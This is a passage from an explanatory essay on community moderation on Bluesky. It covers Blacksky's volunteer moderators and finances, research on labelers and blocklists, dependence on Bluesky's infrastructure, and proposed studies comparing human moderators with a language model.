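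In late 2024, Blacksky also relied on dozens of people who worked mostly for free, and Fraser admitted that the influx of users after the US election would have broken the service if the team had not been ready. In April 2026, Blacksky was recruiting "peer moderators". It says it prioritizes Black moderators who understand its members' cultures, and that its moderators include queer, trans and disabled people. Its guidelines do not specify how many moderators there are, how many are paid or how many reports they handle.

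For comparison, Bluesky received 6.48 million user reports in 2024 and had expanded its team to roughly 100 moderators. If 100 people had shared those reports equally, each would have had about 250 per working day. Bluesky also began offering its moderators psychological counselling that September. A small volunteer team could not handle that many reports, although Blacksky presumably receives far fewer.

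Blacksky is also short of money. In September 2026, its page on the fundraising site Open Collective showed about $6,158 a month in subscriptions, towards a goal of $7,500. That is about $74,000 a year, which might pay one full-time employee in the United States before server costs. Spread across 3 million community members, it is about a fifth of a cent per member per month. Blacksky may have other income, but the page describes the project as relying entirely on user subscriptions. Rando sees an advantage in this, because Blacksky has no shareholders to satisfy. The disadvantage is that members who want better moderation have to pay for it or do it themselves, while users of a commercial platform get its moderation free.

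Better software can save some time. Many labelers can use Ozone, a free moderation program that Bluesky developed for its own staff. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026) announced an update in May that lets teams divide reports into queues, assign them to moderators and keep a log of what happened to each report. Such logs could also help a community check its moderators, if the moderators agreed to publish a version without personal details.

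### Labelers across the network

Unlike most labelers, Blacksky deals mainly with racism. Balduf and colleagues measured the labeling system soon after Bluesky opened it to outsiders in March 2024. By 1 May, 62 accounts had registered as labelers, but only 36 had ever issued a label. Outside labelers still issued 88.7 per cent of the labels in April, far more than Bluesky itself.

That percentage overstates the importance of community moderation. The busiest independent labeler marked images that lacked a text description for blind users, and had issued almost 18 times as many labels as the next busiest. Others marked animated images, AI-generated pictures or spoilers for the game *Final Fantasy XIV*. Most labelers avoided hate speech. The busiest ones usually responded within seconds, which suggests that they were automated, while labels such as "threat" and "intolerant" took longer and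 probably came from people. Volunteers had therefore taken on the tasks that were easiest to automate and mostly avoided the judgments that most depend on knowing a community.

The system has grown since then. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) found 307 active labelers in April 2025. Independent labelers had issued 34.5 million labels, and Bluesky had issued 12.3 million. The study does not report how many of the new labels concerned hate speech, or whether they were accurate.

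### Blocking by 34 million users

Sokoto and colleagues focused on blocking on Bluesky, where users can block accounts one by one or subscribe to a *blocklist*, which blocks everyone on a list that another user maintains. Both kinds of block are public, so the researchers could study them across 34 million accounts.

About 28 per cent of Bluesky users had been blocked by at least one other person, and about 9 per cent were on a blocklist with at least one subscriber. Bluesky itself had taken down about 3 per cent of accounts. Users had blocked 61.5 per cent of these accounts but not the rest, which suggests that communities still need a platform to catch some offenders.

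Blocklists give a few people a lot of power over what others see. Only 0.043 per cent of users, or about 15,000 people, created the lists that had subscribers. Seventy-nine people made the 100 most popular lists, which had two-thirds of all subscriptions. When one of these people adds an account to a list, it disappears for every subscriber without their being asked. Nearly a third of the accounts on blocklists had never posted anything. Some of those may be spam accounts that aren't active yet, but users have also described being listed by mistake after harmless or very little activity.

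Blacksky's early history shows that such mistakes can harm a minority. In June 2023, Fraser noticed that several of Bluesky's biggest accounts were blocking large numbers of Black users. Some of the blockers later said they had been trying to protect themselves from an alleged serial harasser and had become overzealous. Fraser responded with a public list of accounts that had blocked Black people disproportionately. He called it the Green List, after a guidebook Black motorists once used to learn which towns to avoid. He deleted it after several people apologized, but revived it when the accusations continued. Moderators now use it for accounts they consider harmful.

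Lists meant for community moderation can themselves be used for abuse. Sheffield (2025), in *User ban controversy reveals Bluesky's decentralized aspiration isn't reality*, reports complaints about defamatory list names and about stalkers who added people to numerous lists out of revenge. In April 2025, Bluesky began to use automated checks on reported lists because people were using list names for targeted abuse.

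Sokoto and colleagues also found that the average user on a blocklist scored 0.66 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for users whom nobody had blocked. This suggests that blocklists mostly contain people who write abusive posts. However, each score came from the person's single most toxic post, and people on blocklists posted about 73 times as often, so they had many more chances to write a toxic one. The difference remained when the researchers compared users with similar visibility. The scores also came from an automated detector, and other detectors have flagged descriptions of racism as toxic, so a Black user who often describes racism could appear to deserve a block.

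The researchers trained a model to predict which users get blocked by anyone, and it relied mostly on popularity and activity, not toxicity. Models trained on a single blocklist were usually much more accurate and relied more on the topics and behaviour the list was about. Blocklists therefore seem to follow distinct standards, as their supporters hope, though a consistent standard can still be a bad one, such as a dislike of people who discuss politics.

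Bluesky users tended to post more and gain more likes and followers in the four weeks after they had received a given number of blocks, and the total toxicity of their posts rose. Sokoto and colleagues suggest that blocking may draw attention to people or provoke them into posting more, though many may not have known they were blocked because Bluesky does not tell them. Alternatively, a post that spreads widely may attract both blocks and followers, and the study's statistical adjustments may not fully account for this.

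These results are not necessarily a failure for a person who wants to avoid an abuser, because the abuser can gain 1,000 followers without reaching anyone who has blocked him. But blocking does not stop him from harming a community by persuading those followers to hate it.

### Dependence on the host

BlackPeopleTwitter exists entirely on Reddit. Its moderators can invent rules, but only with the tools Reddit provides, and they adapted their check mark from a general feature for tagging users. If Reddit changed those tools or closed the forum, its members would have to find each other somewhere else.

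Bluesky users lose less when they leave a data server, because they can move their account to another one and keep their followers and posts. Blacksky runs such a server, and people who move to it get some extra features. But in 2024, Bluesky still controlled the main relay and application server, which Balduf and colleagues called the system's "choke points". A community could set any rules it liked, but it could still lose a member if Bluesky deleted that member's account.

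Blacksky has tried to reduce this dependence. In October 2025, Sheffield reported that Blacksky had built versions of all the main services but still used Bluesky's application server because the free version of the software was slower, so it remained subject to some of Bluesky's moderation decisions. By August 2026, Rando was describing Blacksky as an independently run app with its own infrastructure. If that includes a full application server, Blacksky can now keep showing its users an account that Bluesky has banned. Its feed still uses Bluesky's automated labels, but being able to switch them off gives a community more power.

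An independent community that hosts other people's posts also has to find and remove illegal material itself, a job that a labeler can leave to Bluesky. Blacksky has to do this on a small budget.

### Comparisons nobody has made

Nobody appears to have measured whether Black users see less abuse with Blacksky's moderation than with Bluesky's alone or with a current language model. The closest evidence is Bluesky's report that a system for filtering replies had cut user reports of anti-social behaviour by 79 per cent by October 2025. This supports moderation by platform-run software, but reports can also fall because people stop making them, and the figure does not show whether Black users benefited as much as others.

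Nobody has compared wrongful decisions either. Researchers could take 1,000 reported posts, including many with reclaimed slurs, and collect verdicts from Blacksky's moderators, Bluesky's moderators and a language model that had read Blacksky's guide. Black users who do not moderate could then judge the same posts without seeing the verdicts. If the model did as well as Blacksky's moderators, the community could keep writing the rules and spare its volunteers much of the reading. If it did much worse on reclaimed slurs, Blacksky would have a strong reason to keep people reviewing those cases.

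Researchers would need a different test to find out whether Blacksky's labeler protects people. They could offer it to a randomly chosen half of the new Black users who wanted it and ask the other half to wait three months. They could then compare how much abuse each group saw, how freely people posted and how many left. They would also have to count volunteers' unpaid hours and the distress of reading abuse, which do not appear in any budget. Coghill hints at a project with outside researchers in 2027, but does not say what it will measure.
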